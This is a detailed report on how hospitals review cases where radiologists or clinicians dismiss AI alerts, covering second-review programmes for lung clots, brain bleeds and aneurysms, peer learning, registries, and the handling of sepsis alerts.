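In the ED-X programme, the first radiologist had to agree before anyone changed the report. This is fair to her and lets her learn from the case, but she may have gone home or may still disagree. English breast-screening centres send disagreements between two readers to a third reader or a group. Urgent scans need a faster process. The reviewer should call the treating doctor as soon as they believe the first report is wrong, and mention it if the first radiologist disagrees. The addendum can follow once the two radiologists have settled the matter.

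The addendum should describe the finding, its location, and when and to whom the radiologist reported it. The treating doctor also needs a call, because a changed report may go unread if the patient has already left the emergency department.

The log should show how each case moved through the steps. An invented entry for the woman in the opening case might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
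| AI result | Clot in a branch of the right pulmonary artery, 14:06 |
| Alert | Opened at 14:09 and dismissed |
| Signed report | No clot, 14:15 |
| Reason given | Breathing artefact |
| Reviewer's ruling | Clot present, 16:40 |
| Treating doctor | Called at 16:45 |
| First radiologist | Agreed at 16:55, addendum at 17:05 |
| Cause | Seen but misinterpreted |
| Treatment | Blood thinner started at 17:30 |

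The most useful interval in this entry is the two and a half hours between the wrong report and the call. A hospital that records only the addendum's date can't tell whether the correction came in time to affect the patient's care.

### Peer learning or scoring

Radiologists in many US departments have scored one another's work. In *RADPEER*, a programme of the American College of Radiology, a radiologist who reads a new scan also scores the report on the patient's earlier one. The pancreatic cancer study used the RADPEER scale, on which 1 means agreement, 2 an understandable miss and 3 a miss the radiologist should have avoided.

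In peer learning, colleagues discuss errors for teaching, without assigning scores and often without naming the radiologist. According to the Radiological Society of North America's *Peer Learning Across the Globe*, 97% of British hospitals hold meetings where radiologists discuss anonymised cases.

ACR Bulletin's *Bringing Peer Learning to Accreditation* describes how ACR came to accept peer learning for accreditation, and notes that in nearly 20 years nobody had shown that scoring reviews had a meaningful effect. The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, still wants data on each clinician's performance about every nine months, but ACR's *Peer Learning FAQs* explain that the data need not come from scored reviews. ACR also announced RADPEER QI, which combines review and peer learning, for summer 2026.

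Peer learning suits AI discordances better than scored peer review. Scoring would hold radiologists responsible for faults such as the five failed or late notifications in the ED-X programme. It would also reward accepting every alert, since a radiologist who does so never has a report that contradicts one. And the cases are not a fair sample of anyone's work, because they include only errors that the AI can detect.

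Unlike colleagues picking cases, software selects scans without regard to who read them, which may remove the bias of reviewing a colleague's work, AuntMinnie reports of a study on missed liver lesions. This makes the cases good teaching material. Peer learning can fail to deal with a radiologist who repeatedly makes dangerous errors, so a hospital also needs a separate process for serious concerns, with clear rules on who may see the review files.

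### Showing the AI result before reading or after signing

In the ED-X programme, radiologists could see the AI result while they read. The US company Virtual Radiologic (vRad), whose radiologists read scans remotely for hospitals, uses the AI result only after the radiologist has signed the report. Its chief medical officer, Ben Strong, told Carey in *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* that this is because radiologists show a measurable bias when they see an AI result at the start. A language model checks the signed report for a critical finding, and software compares its answer with the AI result. If they differ, a second radiologist arbitrates and returns the case to the first, who decides whether to change the report.

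vRad's own article, *AI Quality Assurance Models Saving Lives and Millions in Avoided Med-Mal*, gives a slightly different account, in which a quality committee reviews the case, corrects the report if necessary and notifies the care team. It reports that nearly all notifications go out within a day, and most within hours. The company's target is an average of less than two hours. vRad also uses AI to move urgent scans to the top of the radiologist's list without telling the radiologist why. All of this is the company's description of a service it sells, and neither account compares the design with one that shows the AI result first.

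The main benefit is an independent first reading, since the radiologist can't copy a false alert she hasn't seen. She also can't override an alert until the reviewer returns the case and she declines to change her report. That is a good time to ask for a written reason, because a colleague has already found the AI's finding credible.

The drawback is that the wrong report goes out first. Even a correction within two hours may come too late for a patient with a brain bleed, or reach an emergency doctor who has already sent the patient home. A compromise is to show the AI result after the radiologist reaches a conclusion but before she signs, as the German breast-screening safety net does. For lung clots the result would often be ready by then, since radiologists in the study by Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues typically signed about nine minutes after the alert.

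Leaving this second review to the radiologist's discretion is unlikely to work. At the Australian hospital studied in *Retrospective analysis and prospective validation of an AI-based software for intracranial haemorrhage*, the software ran on separate computers in the reading rooms, and radiologists used it to check scans they had already reviewed. Nine of the 26 who answered a survey did not use it.

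### When AI finds something on an old scan

Hospitals also run AI on scans that radiologists have already read, to test a product or to measure how much the radiologists miss. When the AI turns up a real finding, the patient's doctors may still believe that the scan was clear.

After a neuroradiologist confirmed the missed bleeds, the Australian team informed the emergency department and added addenda to the reports. The emergency department contacted the two patients who had not had another scan, and neither had lasting harm. The team could trace the patients because it had removed their identities only while the scans were outside the hospital's network, and restored them when the results came back. A hospital that permanently removes identities from a test set can't do this follow-up.

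Telling patients about missed findings becomes harder as the number of findings grows. At Northwell, an AI analyzed brain scans without showing its alerts to the radiologists. Russo reports in *AI catches aneurysms hiding in brain scans* that specialists then confirmed 55 aneurysms (weak, bulging sections of an artery) that were missing from the radiology reports. An untreated aneurysm can remain dangerous for years, whereas the immediate danger from a lung clot on a three-year-old scan has usually passed.

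Radiology leaders at Emory University discussed the limits of the duty to report unexpected findings and described their conclusions in the ACR Bulletin (2023). Most agreed that in current care, radiologists have the same responsibility to report these findings whether or not they use AI. For large collections of old scans, they thought it might be impracticable to review every case and report every finding. They suggested weighing the AI's accuracy, the condition, the number of cases, the staff available to check them, the age of the scans and whether the patients are still easy to reach. They could not agree on whether the patient's record should include AI findings that a radiologist has rejected.

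A hospital should write its review rule before it runs the software, because a rule written afterwards may depend on how many findings there are. A reasonable minimum would be to have a radiologist check every AI-only finding of a dangerous, treatable condition on recent scans, and to tell the treating doctor about each confirmed one. If the hospital can't staff that, it should run the software on fewer scans.

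### What the ACR-SIIM practice parameter asks for

The ACR's council approved a practice parameter on imaging AI in May 2026 (ACR, 2026). The college wrote it with the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine (SIIM) as professional guidance, and its preamble warns against treating it as a legal standard of care.

Under the ACR parameter, practices "should" track how each AI model performs. They "may" also monitor how often radiologists override or modify its results, to find radiologists who need training and models that work poorly. The parameter doesn't recommend that radiologists give reasons for overriding the AI.

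Practices "should" periodically examine complications and adverse events that may be related to AI in their existing peer review or peer learning. This would cover fewer cases than a second review of overridden alerts. The ED-X team reported no adverse outcomes among its 18 missed clots, so a practice that reviewed only adverse events might never have discussed them.

The parameter also advises practices to consider whether radiologists should mention the AI output in their reports and note any disagreement with it, which some US states may require. It recommends against permanently storing AI output that a radiologist has not incorporated into the report. A hospital that follows this advice needs to decide where to keep its log of rejected alerts.

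### What the Assess-AI registry collects

Many departments have no routine monitoring to build on. In the interview study *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*, ten participants did not monitor their AI at all, often because they were still testing it. Participants who had evaluated a product commonly compared its results with the radiology reports by hand.

The ACR's Assess-AI registry automates that comparison. Hospitals submit details of the scan, the AI result, patient demographics and the text of the radiology report, according to ACR's *Assess-AI FAQs*. They remove identifying information except the scan date. A language model then answers a question such as whether the radiologist reported bleeding inside the skull, and the registry compares the answer with the AI result. Each hospital can see how often the two disagree and how its rate compares with the national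 rate and with those of similar hospitals. Hospitals can investigate individual disagreements locally with a tool called ACR Forensics. AuntMinnie reported in *SIIM* that 26 health systems with 171 facilities had enrolled by June 2026.

The ACR calls the extracted conclusion "surrogate ground truth" because a model infers it from the report and no radiologist checks it. Like IHE's estimate, the comparison also treats the radiologist as correct. It would therefore have counted all 115 discordant scans in the ED-X programme against the software, including the 18 on which the software was right.

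None of the four kinds of data shows whether the radiologist saw the alert, why she disagreed or what a reviewer decided. A hospital could learn from Assess-AI that its radiologists disagree with their bleed software twice as often as radiologists elsewhere. To find out whether the radiologists or the software is right, it would still need to adjudicate its own cases.

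## What second review of imaging alerts has caught

From September 2021 to February 2023, Aidoc's software analysed 32,501 lung scans for clots across Northwell Health, and radiologists read the scans with access to its results. The software and the radiologists agreed on 97.8% of them. Northwell had specialist chest radiologists re-examine the rest, and they sided with the first radiologist in 88.7% of cases, according to Iversen.

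### Missed clots at Northwell

The specialists confirmed 26 clots that only the software had reported. They sided with the radiologist in 85.6% of such cases, so the 26 clots were the remaining 14.4% of about 180 cases (26 ÷ 0.144). Reviewers therefore examined about seven scans for each missed clot, much as in the ED-X programme, where about one review in six found one. Because this estimate is based on only 26 clots, the true figure could be anywhere from five to ten scans per missed clot.

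Over about 18 months, this comes to ten reviews and one or two missed clots a month in a 19-hospital system. Other hospitals may have more to review, because Northwell's radiologists accepted nearly 94% of the software's alerts, compared with 84% in the study by Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues.

Northwell also reviewed roughly 535 cases in which the radiologist had reported a clot and the software had not. The specialists agreed with the software in about one in ten, so some 55 patients had a reported clot that the specialists could not confirm, about twice as many as had a missed clot. A hospital that reviews only the AI's unaccepted alerts will leave these reports uncorrected.

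Older articles give a much more favourable figure for the software. At a radiology conference in December 2024 (covered by AuntMinnie), Shlomit Goldberg-Stein, who led the Northwell study, reported that the software had been right in 163 of 708 disagreements, or 23%, and in 37% of those where only the software had flagged a clot. At the 37% rate, reviewers would need fewer than three reviews, on average, to find a missed clot.

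The published study covers the same number of scans and almost the same number of disagreements, yet the software was right in only 11.3% of them. So most of the change must come from how the team classified or ruled on the disagreements, but neither news account explains it. A hospital planning its own scheme should use the published figures and expect some of its own rulings to change if experts re-examine the same faint clots.

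### Earlier programmes

Other hospitals had already tried second review on a smaller scale or with narrower rules. The programme in *Cross-Check QA* ran in one health system from March 2020 to September 2022. It reviewed only highly probable findings that the radiologist had not opened. The software analysed 111,674 scans and raised 12,412 alerts, of which 46 qualified for review. Reviewers confirmed 26 missed brain bleeds, lung clots and neck fractures, or one miss for fewer than every two reviews. In 85% of these cases, the team corrected the report and documented its call to the treating doctor within 24 hours.

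That is about one review every three weeks, which almost any department could manage. But the programme can't show how many of the alerts radiologists opened and dismissed were real.

For *Utility of Artificial Intelligence Tool as a Prospective Radiology Peer Reviewer* (2019), Rao, Zohrabian and colleagues at Yale ran brain-bleed software on 5,585 head scans that radiologists had read without it and reported as free of bleeding. It flagged 28, and three neuroradiologists agreed that 16 of those did show a bleed. The radiologists had missed 1.6% of the bleeds that they or the software found. According to Health Imaging, 101 radiologists had read the scans, and calcium or image artefacts explained nearly a third of the flags.

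Wismüller, Stockmaster and Vosoughi (2022), in *Re-defining Radiology Quality Assurance (QA)*, included a small randomised comparison in their test of a form of second review called AQUARIUS. Over 47 days, bleed software analysed 1,936 emergency head scans and found suspected bleeding in 381. The researchers switched off the flag in the radiologists' worklist for a random half of those 381.

Language software found 29 scans with an AI finding and an apparently negative report. It had misread six of the reports, which did mention the bleeding. A neuroradiologist examined the other 23 scans and found six missed bleeds, five among the 191 scans without a flag and one among the 190 with a flag. The difference is too small to rule out chance, but it suggests that a visible alert prevents some misses before any second review. Finding one of these bleeds meant reviewing about five scans with this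 method, compared with about 320 if scans had been picked at random.

Second review has been much less productive for chest X-rays. In the study by Topff and colleagues, reviewers checked about 150 discrepancies for each missed finding they confirmed. The 35 misses were 25 nodules, six cases of pneumothorax and four areas of consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material). Most were subtle. Twelve nodules measured less than a centimetre, and every pneumothorax was small. But one nodule, on an X-ray reported as normal, turned out to be a metastasis of the patient's ovarian cancer.

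A narrower target seems to help. Topff and colleagues cite a programme by Cavallo and colleagues that looked only for unreported lung nodules larger than 6 mm on emergency CT scans. It flagged 50 of 19,246 scans, and 34 of the reports received an addendum.

The share of flags that reviewers confirm depends on the finding, even with a single method. In *A real-world evaluation of the diagnostic accuracy of radiologists*, reviewers at a British hospital trust confirmed 11.5% of the AI's discordant findings for lung clots, 9.2% for lung nodules and 43.2% for a widened aorta. Some of the nodule flags were wrong because the language software did not recognise words radiologists had used, such as "lesion". The aorta figure is less impressive than it looks, because there is no agreed international way to measure much of the vessel and two careful readers can differ.

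### Programmes from 2025 and 2026

Newer programmes often use a language model to read the reports. Aidoc summarises a study of one such programme, covering 11,999 lung scans between April 2023 and June 2024. The language model's reading of the report differed from the result of Aidoc's clot software on 373 scans, and on 111 of these only the clot software had found a clot. Reviewers checked the 29 of these scans where the radiologist had not opened the software's result, and found four missed clots.

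The same programme also monitors the software for deterioration. Its designers calculated that a fall of two or three percentage points in specificity would double or triple the number of disagreements, and that the programme would detect this within about three weeks. Most scans show no clot, so even a small drop in specificity produces many extra false alarms. A hospital whose review queue doubles should therefore check the software before it questions its radiologists.

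Language models also make it possible to monitor very large numbers of scans. Radiology Partners, a large US group of radiology practices, uses them to compare reports with AI results before and after it introduces a tool, according to Radiology Business' *How Radiology Partners is using large language models to monitor AI deployment*. Rohren and colleagues studied 332,809 head scans, including 13,569 that the bleed software had flagged. The odds of a false alarm were about seven times higher on Philips scanners and nearly four times higher when the image contained artefacts. A hospital with several makes of scanner could use such results to predict which sites will send reviewers the most false alarms.

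In Northwell's aneurysm study, where radiologists never saw the alerts, the software flagged 101 findings on 3,856 scans that the radiologists had not, and 55 were confirmed as aneurysms, according to Russo. The radiologists had found 30 aneurysms that the software missed.

At the other extreme, Sodhi-Kalra, Jha and Digumarthy (2026), in *AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT*, compared nodule software with the reports of specialist chest radiologists and found at least one difference on 546 of 650 scans. An expert reviewer agreed with the original report in all but two cases. The researchers also counted disagreements about a nodule's size, its position in the lung or the number of nodules, so most of the differences could not have exposed a missed nodule. A second-review scheme that used the same definition would send reviewers about 84% of similar scans.

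The largest review of this kind was part of a lung cancer trial in England. According to *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*, experts reviewed 26,505 X-rays on which the AI and the report differed about at least one finding. They recommended some action for 4,994, or about one in five. The paper's abstract instead gives 6,750, which matches the other numbers only if it includes 1,756 X-rays that nobody reviewed.

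These 4,994 cases are not all missed findings. A radiologist may have reported a suspicious mass correctly and disagreed with the AI only about fluid around the lung. The researchers knew of only a few cases where the first reader had definitely made an error, though they had not finished analysing them.

The table below compares the programmes that reported how many misses they confirmed. For programmes that reviewed both kinds of disagreement, it includes only cases where the AI reported something the radiologist did not. For the lung nodule study, it includes every scan with any difference, and the two "misses" are reports the expert disagreed with.

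| Programme | Target | Did radiologists have the AI result? | Scans | Cases reviewed | Misses confirmed | Reviews per miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northwell (Iversen) | Lung clots | Yes | 32,501 | About 180 | 26 | 7 |
| *Cross-Check QA* | Brain bleeds, lung clots, neck fractures | Yes, but unopened | 111,674 | 46 | 26 | 1.8 |
| Language-model programme (Aidoc) | Lung clots | Yes, but unopened | 11,999 | 29 | 4 | 7 |
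| AQUARIUS (Wismüller and colleagues) | Brain bleeds | Flag shown for half | 1,936 | 29 | 6 | 5 |
| Yale (Rao and colleagues) | Brain bleeds | No | 6,565 | 28 | 16 | 1.8 |
| Northwell (Russo) | Brain aneurysms | No | 3,856 | 101 | 55 | 1.8 |
| Topff and colleagues | Chest X-ray findings | No | 25,104 | 5,289 | 35 | 151 |
| Sodhi-Kalra and colleagues | Lung nodules | Yes | 650 | 546 | 2 | 273 |

### Why unopened alerts may hide more misses

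Reviewers confirmed 57% of the flagged cases in Cross-Check and 14% at Northwell. One likely reason for the gap is that radiologists at Northwell had already looked at the alerts and dismissed them, whereas no radiologist had weighed the AI's finding in the Cross-Check cases.

Studies in which radiologists never had the AI result support this explanation. Reviewers confirmed 57% of the flags at Yale and 54% in the aneurysm study. *Retrospective batch analysis to evaluate the diagnostic accuracy* reported the highest share, with 60 lung clots that radiologists had missed and only two false alarms from the software. The aneurysm study is an especially useful comparison because it took place at Northwell, where reviewers confirmed only 14% of the lung-clot alerts that radiologists had not accepted.

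The programme that Aidoc describes is evidence against it. Its reviewers also looked only at unopened alerts, yet they confirmed just four of 29. Chance is unlikely to explain such a large difference from Cross-Check. Cross-Check also reviewed only findings that the software rated as highly probable, which may have mattered more than whether anyone had opened the result. It covered bleeds and fractures as well as clots.

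Northwell's 180 cases probably include both unopened and dismissed alerts. Suppose that 20 were unopened and that 57% of those were real. They would account for about 11 of the 26 missed clots. The other 15 would be among the 160 dismissed alerts, and finding each one would take more than ten reviews. With this invented split, reviewing only the unopened alerts would take a ninth of the work and find fewer than half of the missed clots.

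A hospital that starts by reviewing unopened alerts should also review a sample of rejected ones, because only that sample will show what a review of unopened alerts misses.

### Differences between patient groups

Williams, Gandomi and colleagues, in *Sociodemographic Disparities in Diagnostic Discordance Between Radiologists and a Commercial AI Algorithm*, compared radiologists' readings with the software's on 29,492 lung scans at Northwell from June 2021 to February 2023. After adjusting for other characteristics, they found the odds of a disagreement were 65% higher for patients over 65 than for younger patients, and 25% higher for Black patients (confidence interval 4% to 52%). The odds of a disagreement fell by about 8% each quarter.

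The analysis does not show whether the software made more errors on these patients' scans or radiologists missed more of their clots, and the two explanations call for different responses. If the software raises more false alarms for older patients, reviewers will spend more time per clot found in this group. If it overlooks more of their clots, it will catch fewer of the radiologists' misses, and second review will protect older patients less well. This problem would be hard to spot because a clot the software overlooks produces no alert to review.

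Sodhi-Kalra and colleagues found no significant difference in discordance between men and women or between patients under and over 60. But their definition of discordance was so broad that it could easily have hidden a difference in missed nodules.

Hospitals can record each patient's age, sex and ethnicity in the review log and compare the share of alerts that reviewers confirm in each group. Northwell's 26 missed clots would be too few for this, and a smaller hospital would need to pool its cases with those of other hospitals.

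### Misses that second review can't find

When the AI and the radiologist both miss a finding, there is no disagreement to trigger a second review. In the English lung cancer trial, both had judged the chest X-ray normal for 33 of the 558 patients with lung cancer. Those 33 patients had a median time to diagnosis of 177 days, compared with 106 days for the 53 patients whose X-ray only the AI had marked abnormal. Some of the 33 cancers may not have been visible on the X-ray.

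Second reviewers can also miss cancers or find nothing to act on. In the same trial, the experts saw no need for action on one group of X-rays they reviewed, but 57 cancers were later found in that group.

Most of the other studies assumed that a scan was correctly read if the software and the radiologist agreed. Northwell's radiologists had a reported sensitivity of 99.2% for lung clots, but the 26 misses behind that figure are only the ones that the software found. The aneurysm study allows a rough estimate of what such figures leave out:

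1. The radiologists had found about 141 aneurysms, and the software had found all but 30 of these, or 79%.
2. If the software also found 79% of the aneurysms that the radiologists missed, then its 55 finds imply about 70 radiologist misses in total.
3. That leaves about 15 aneurysms that neither found.

The true number is probably higher, because small aneurysms that radiologists struggle to see are often hard for software to detect too. The estimate works only because the radiologists read the scans without seeing the alerts. The same method would be less reliable for the lung-clot study, where the alerts influenced what the radiologists reported.

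A study can directly count the findings that both radiologists and software miss if experts establish the correct diagnosis for every scan. In *External validation of a commercial AI system for pulmonary embolism detection*, radiologists working alone missed 17 clots, the software missed seven, and radiologists and software together missed two.

Second review also can't help with scans that the software never analysed. In a study of lung clots found by chance, *Incidental pulmonary embolism detection on routine contrast-enhanced computed tomography*, the software did not process 21.3% of the eligible scans. It found 65.6% of the clots on the scans it did process, and 60.0% of the clots on all eligible scans. The software that Topff and colleagues tested could not handle X-rays taken from front to back. This excluded bedside X-rays, which are often of patients too ill to stand. A hospital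 should therefore track how many eligible scans produce no AI result, because its review log will not include them.

Comparing the AI result with the report can also miss errors of judgement. If a radiologist describes a nodule but wrongly calls it harmless, both the report and the AI result record the nodule, so the comparison finds no discrepancy. Topff and colleagues note this gap in their method, though they cite estimates that 60% to 80% of radiology errors are failures to see the finding.

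Reviewers could find misses shared by the AI and the radiologist by reading a random sample of scans on which the two agree, but at the rate estimated for aneurysms, they would have to read about 250 such scans to find one. A second AI system could narrow the search. Carey, in *Model monitors radiology AI tools for potential failures*, describes work at Stanford on a model that looks for findings that commercial bleed software has missed, without needing the radiologist's report. It could flag a scan that both the radiologist and the first system had judged normal, although two systems trained on similar scans may well overlook the same faint bleed.

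Later diagnoses can also reveal shared misses, as they did in the lung cancer trial. To find them, a hospital could keep a quarterly list of patients who developed a clot or a brain bleed soon after a negative scan.

### Whether patients did better

None of these programmes compared the health of patients with and without second review. Cross-Check measured how quickly the team corrected reports. Topff and colleagues had no data on patient outcomes and relied on radiologists' opinions of which misses mattered. In the English trial, experts reviewed disagreements whether or not the AI had moved the X-ray up the queue, so the trial could not show the effect of the reviews.

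The ED-X team came closer, recording that 17 of its 18 patients received blood thinners after the correction. But the treatment may not have helped them, especially if the clots were small. Aidoc summarises another study in which the software found ten clots that radiologists had missed. All ten were in the smaller branches of the lung arteries, and a review of the patients' charts found no harm and no later diagnosis of a clot. Ten patients are too few to show that such misses are harmless, because even if one in five patients came to harm, there would be about a one-in-ten chance of seeing no harm among ten.

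Studies of AI alerts as a whole have not found a clear benefit to patients either. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues found no fall in deaths after the introduction of lung-clot software, and researchers at Yale found that using AI to prioritise lung scans did not shorten reporting times or hospital stays, according to AuntMinnie's *ARRS* (2026). But these results concern alerts to the first reader, and second review could help even where faster reading does not.

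Death rates would be a poor test of second review. If treatment prevented 20 deaths per 100 patients, correcting Northwell's 26 missed clots would have prevented about five deaths. If most of the clots were small and treatment prevented only 2 deaths per 100, it would have prevented about 0.5. At the 30-day death rate of roughly 5% that Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues observed, about 1,600 of 32,501 patients would die anyway, and a difference of five would be too small to detect.

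A more practical measure is what the treating doctor did after each correction. Reviewers can record whether the patient was still in the hospital, whether the treatment changed, and whether a further test confirmed the finding. When a reviewer could not confirm a reported clot, they can also record whether the doctor stopped the blood thinners. These records would at least show how often a correction arrived in time to affect care, and help a hospital decide whether second review is worth the reviewers' time.

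## Dismissed sepsis and deterioration alerts

A reviewer of a dismissed sepsis alert has only the chart to work from. If a nurse dismissed the alert because the patient was chatting and eating lunch, the reviewer will know this only if the nurse wrote it down. A recorded reason therefore matters more for these alerts than for alerts about scans, which a reviewer can re-read.

Treatment can prevent the sepsis that an alert predicts. Suppose that software flags 200 patients, 40 of whom would develop sepsis without treatment. If early antibiotics protect 10 of them, only 30 develop it, and the software's positive predictive value appears to be 15% instead of 20%. Ten of its most useful alerts then count as false alarms. A dismissed alert can be miscounted in the same way, for instance if a doctor decides the patient does not have sepsis but prescribes antibiotics for a chest infection, and the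 antibiotics prevent sepsis.

The usual definition of sepsis can also hide wrongful dismissals. Wong and colleagues used Sepsis-3, which requires failing organs and a suspected infection. They counted an infection as suspected if staff had sent blood or another body fluid for culture and given at least two doses of antibiotics. A patient whose doctor dismissed the alert and ordered neither can't count as a sepsis case, however ill she became, so the dismissal looks correct.

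A hospital can keep alerts from influencing treatment by running the software silently, but reviewers need another method once the alerts are live. The three Boston-area hospitals in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* ran their software silently. Brooks (2024) reports in *Does AI-Driven Tool Improve Evidence-Based Care and Reduce Sepsis Mortality?* that UC San Diego Health ran its sepsis software, COMPOSER, silently for nine months and studied the cases where it misfired.

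### How to judge a dismissal afterwards

The reviewer has to decide whether the dismissal was reasonable given what the clinician could have known. To limit hindsight bias, she can read the chart only up to the minute of the dismissal and write down her ruling before reading on. This requires exact times. *Emergency department nurse-led systematic nursing model for septic shock* describes a rule-based programme in which nurses had to record when each alarm arrived, when they finished assessing the patient and when they notified the doctor.

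Reviewers should decide separately whether the patient had sepsis, using a definition the hospital agrees on before the reviews begin. An advantage of Sepsis-3 is that software can apply it to every chart. For patients who never had a culture or antibiotics, a physician has to judge from the rest of the record. *Evaluation of Sepsis Algorithmic Alerts Among Hospitalized Pediatric Patients in Qatar* relied on physicians' judgement, which confirmed sepsis in 114 children, or 5.9% of those studied. Physicians can disagree, so two should independently judge some of the same cases.

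The reviewer also needs to know when treatment began. Wong and colleagues used the earliest order for antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test (a blood test for poor oxygen supply to the tissues) to mark when clinicians first suspected sepsis. If that order came before the alert, the dismissal probably did not harm the patient. Some software may often alert this late. According to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, Epic's sepsis model reportedly identified high-risk patients in 87% of cases, but in only 63% when researchers used data from before clinicians suspected sepsis. Wong and colleagues found a much smaller drop for the model's second version. Its correct alerts came a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours before the clinicians' first order, depending on the health system.

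A reviewer could work through these questions in order:

| Question | Where to look |
|---|---|
| Had the team already begun to test or treat for sepsis? | Earliest order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture |
| What pointed to infection, or away from it, at the time? | Vital signs, test results and notes up to the dismissal |
| What did the clinician see at the bedside? | The recorded reason and the nurse's notes |
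| Did the patient have sepsis by the agreed definition? | The full chart, after the ruling on the dismissal |
| How long did treatment take? | Time from the alert to the first antibiotic |
| Did the dismissal silence later alerts? | The software's log |

Many hospitals mute alerts for some hours to spare clinicians. The Boston researchers simulated muting for eight hours after each alert. They scored the software by how often it ranked a patient who was about to develop sepsis above one who was not, so guessing would score 50%. Muting lowered the score from 62% to 53%, probably because early false alerts silenced later ones that came closer to the onset of sepsis. A hospital has to weigh that loss against the alert fatigue that muting prevents.

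One option is to make each dismissal expire. *Artificial intelligence–enabled nursing surveillance for pediatric cancer immunotherapy* proposes that nurses be able to mark an alert "deferred with rationale", and that the next nurse on duty see what the bedside check found and when the patient is due for reassessment. A deferral suits a prediction better than a final "rejected" because a patient who isn't septic at noon may become septic by evening.

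No hospital could review every dismissal in this detail. At the threshold the Boston researchers used, about 4,500 of 31,951 hospital stays would have raised an alert in eleven weeks. If clinicians dismissed only the false alerts, reviewers would have 50 charts a day, or more than eight hours' work at ten minutes each. They can start with dismissals that preceded antibiotics, a transfer to intensive care or a death within two days. Reviewing only those cases would overstate how often clinicians are wrong to dismiss alerts, so a hospital that wants to know the true rate also needs to review a random sample of the rest.

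### What clinicians did with TREWS alerts

The most detailed record of dismissed sepsis alerts comes from the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), which Johns Hopkins researchers developed and studied at five hospitals from 2018 to 2020. They published their main results in 2022. The system put an icon beside the patient's name instead of interrupting clinicians with a pop-up. Clinicians who clicked the icon saw what had contributed to the alert and could record whether they thought the patient had sepsis.

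TREWS raised 31,591 alerts in 469,419 hospital visits, according to *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*. Clinicians recorded a judgement on 53% of the alerts within an hour, 73% within three hours and 89% eventually. By contrast, staff at one health system using Epic's model acknowledged only 13% of its alerts in 2023, according to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*.

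Clinicians confirmed sepsis in 38% of the TREWS alerts they judged and dismissed the other 62%. The researchers later classified the same patients from their records. Their counts give approximately this table:

| | Sepsis by later classification | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician confirmed | 5,400 | 5,200 | 10,600 |
| Clinician dismissed | 2,200 | 15,400 | 17,600 |

About one dismissal in eight therefore involved a patient whom the researchers later classified as having sepsis. This is close to the one in seven that reviewers found for clot alerts at Northwell, but the figure is less certain. Clinicians were judging whether the patient had sepsis at that moment, so some of these dismissals were correct. And about half of the alerts that clinicians confirmed were for patients who did not have sepsis under the later classification. Clinicians may have been wrong about these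 patients, or treatment may have prevented the organ failure that the classification required.

After adjustment for measured differences between patients, the median time to the first antibiotic order was 1.85 hours shorter when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours than when clinicians dismissed it or had not answered it by then. Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals* reports that the death rate was also 18.7% lower in relative terms when clinicians confirmed the alert within that time.

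These results do not show that dismissing an alert harmed patients. A clinician who confirms sepsis has usually decided to treat it, so the faster antibiotics may reflect her decision rather than the alert. The comparison also combines dismissed alerts with unanswered ones, and whatever delays a response may also harm the patient in other ways. Freethink gives the example of an overwhelmed care team.

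Clinicians also more often dismissed alerts about septic patients who lacked the typical symptoms or were severely ill in other ways. Such patients are harder to diagnose, and some are more likely to die however clinicians respond to the alert. Roy Adams, one of the researchers, told Freethink that the team had tried to control for as many factors as possible. However, statistical adjustment can account only for factors in the records.

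Another weakness is that the antibiotic comparison included only patients who received an antibiotic within 24 hours of the alert. If a dismissal led a doctor to withhold antibiotics for two days, the analysis excluded that patient, so the true delays after dismissal could be longer than reported.

Clinicians dismissed alerts more often on evening and night shifts, and less often in emergency departments or when they had recently used the system. Hospitals can use this pattern to choose cases for review. A sample of night-time dismissals on the wards, especially for patients without a fever or other typical signs, would probably contain more mistakes than a random sample.

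Randomised trials avoid much of the problem of comparing different kinds of patient. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* describes a Thai trial in which 68% of patients in the AI alert group received antibiotics within an hour, against about 60% under usual care. The trial tested the effect of having alerts, but not of dismissing them. A hospital could test peer review by sending a random half of its dismissed alerts to a second nurse within minutes and comparing how soon the septic patients in each half received antibiotics.

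### Nurses who screen alerts first

Any second look at sepsis needs to be fast, because the median time from a correct alert to the onset of sepsis was two hours in the Boston data. A next-day review can teach clinicians, but it will come too late for most of these patients. Some hospitals therefore have a nurse examine each alert before or alongside the ward team.

Bedside staff often dismiss alerts for reasons unrelated to the patient. *Surviving Sepsis With Tele-ICU Surveillance*, from the American Association of Critical-Care Nurses, describes an intensive care programme that first asked bedside nurses to complete a sepsis screen after each alert. The nurses often dismissed alerts because they were in the middle of other tasks. The programme's leaders then introduced a dedicated nurse to screen patients remotely. Requiring a reason for these dismissals would have helped little, since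 the reason was that the nurses were busy.

UCHealth, a Colorado health system, made a similar change. Its remote nurses monitor up to 500 patients at once, investigate each AI-generated sepsis alert and contact the bedside team if it needs action, according to *UC Health uses remote nurses to monitor AI-driven sepsis alerts*, from AONL, a US association of nurse leaders. UCHealth (2024) adds that when warning signs recur within 60 minutes, the remote team can call the hospital's rapid-response team (emergency staff who go to deteriorating patients) without first consulting the ward. The remote team can therefore call for help even if a ward nurse has dismissed the warnings.

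UCHealth reports that after this change, calls to rapid-response teams rose by 25% and transfers to higher levels of care fell by 8%. It also credits the programme with about 1,000 "saves" a year, whereas AONL had reported 375 lives saved a year some months earlier. The programme's expansion may explain part of the difference, but counting a "save" also requires a judgement about what would have happened otherwise. Neither source compares the patients with a similar group who had no remote nurses.

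WellSpan Health, a group of eight hospitals, has published fuller results, though for rule-based alerts. *Remote Response Team and Customized Alert Settings Help Improve Management of Sepsis* (2023), from AHRQ, the US government's healthcare research agency, describes how each alert enters a remote nurse's work queue. The nurse reviews the chart, contacts the patient's doctor or nurse with a recommendation and then checks that the team has followed it up. WellSpan first tried a team of on-site nurses, but the results faded as those nurses took on other duties. The remote team needed fewer than half as many staff.

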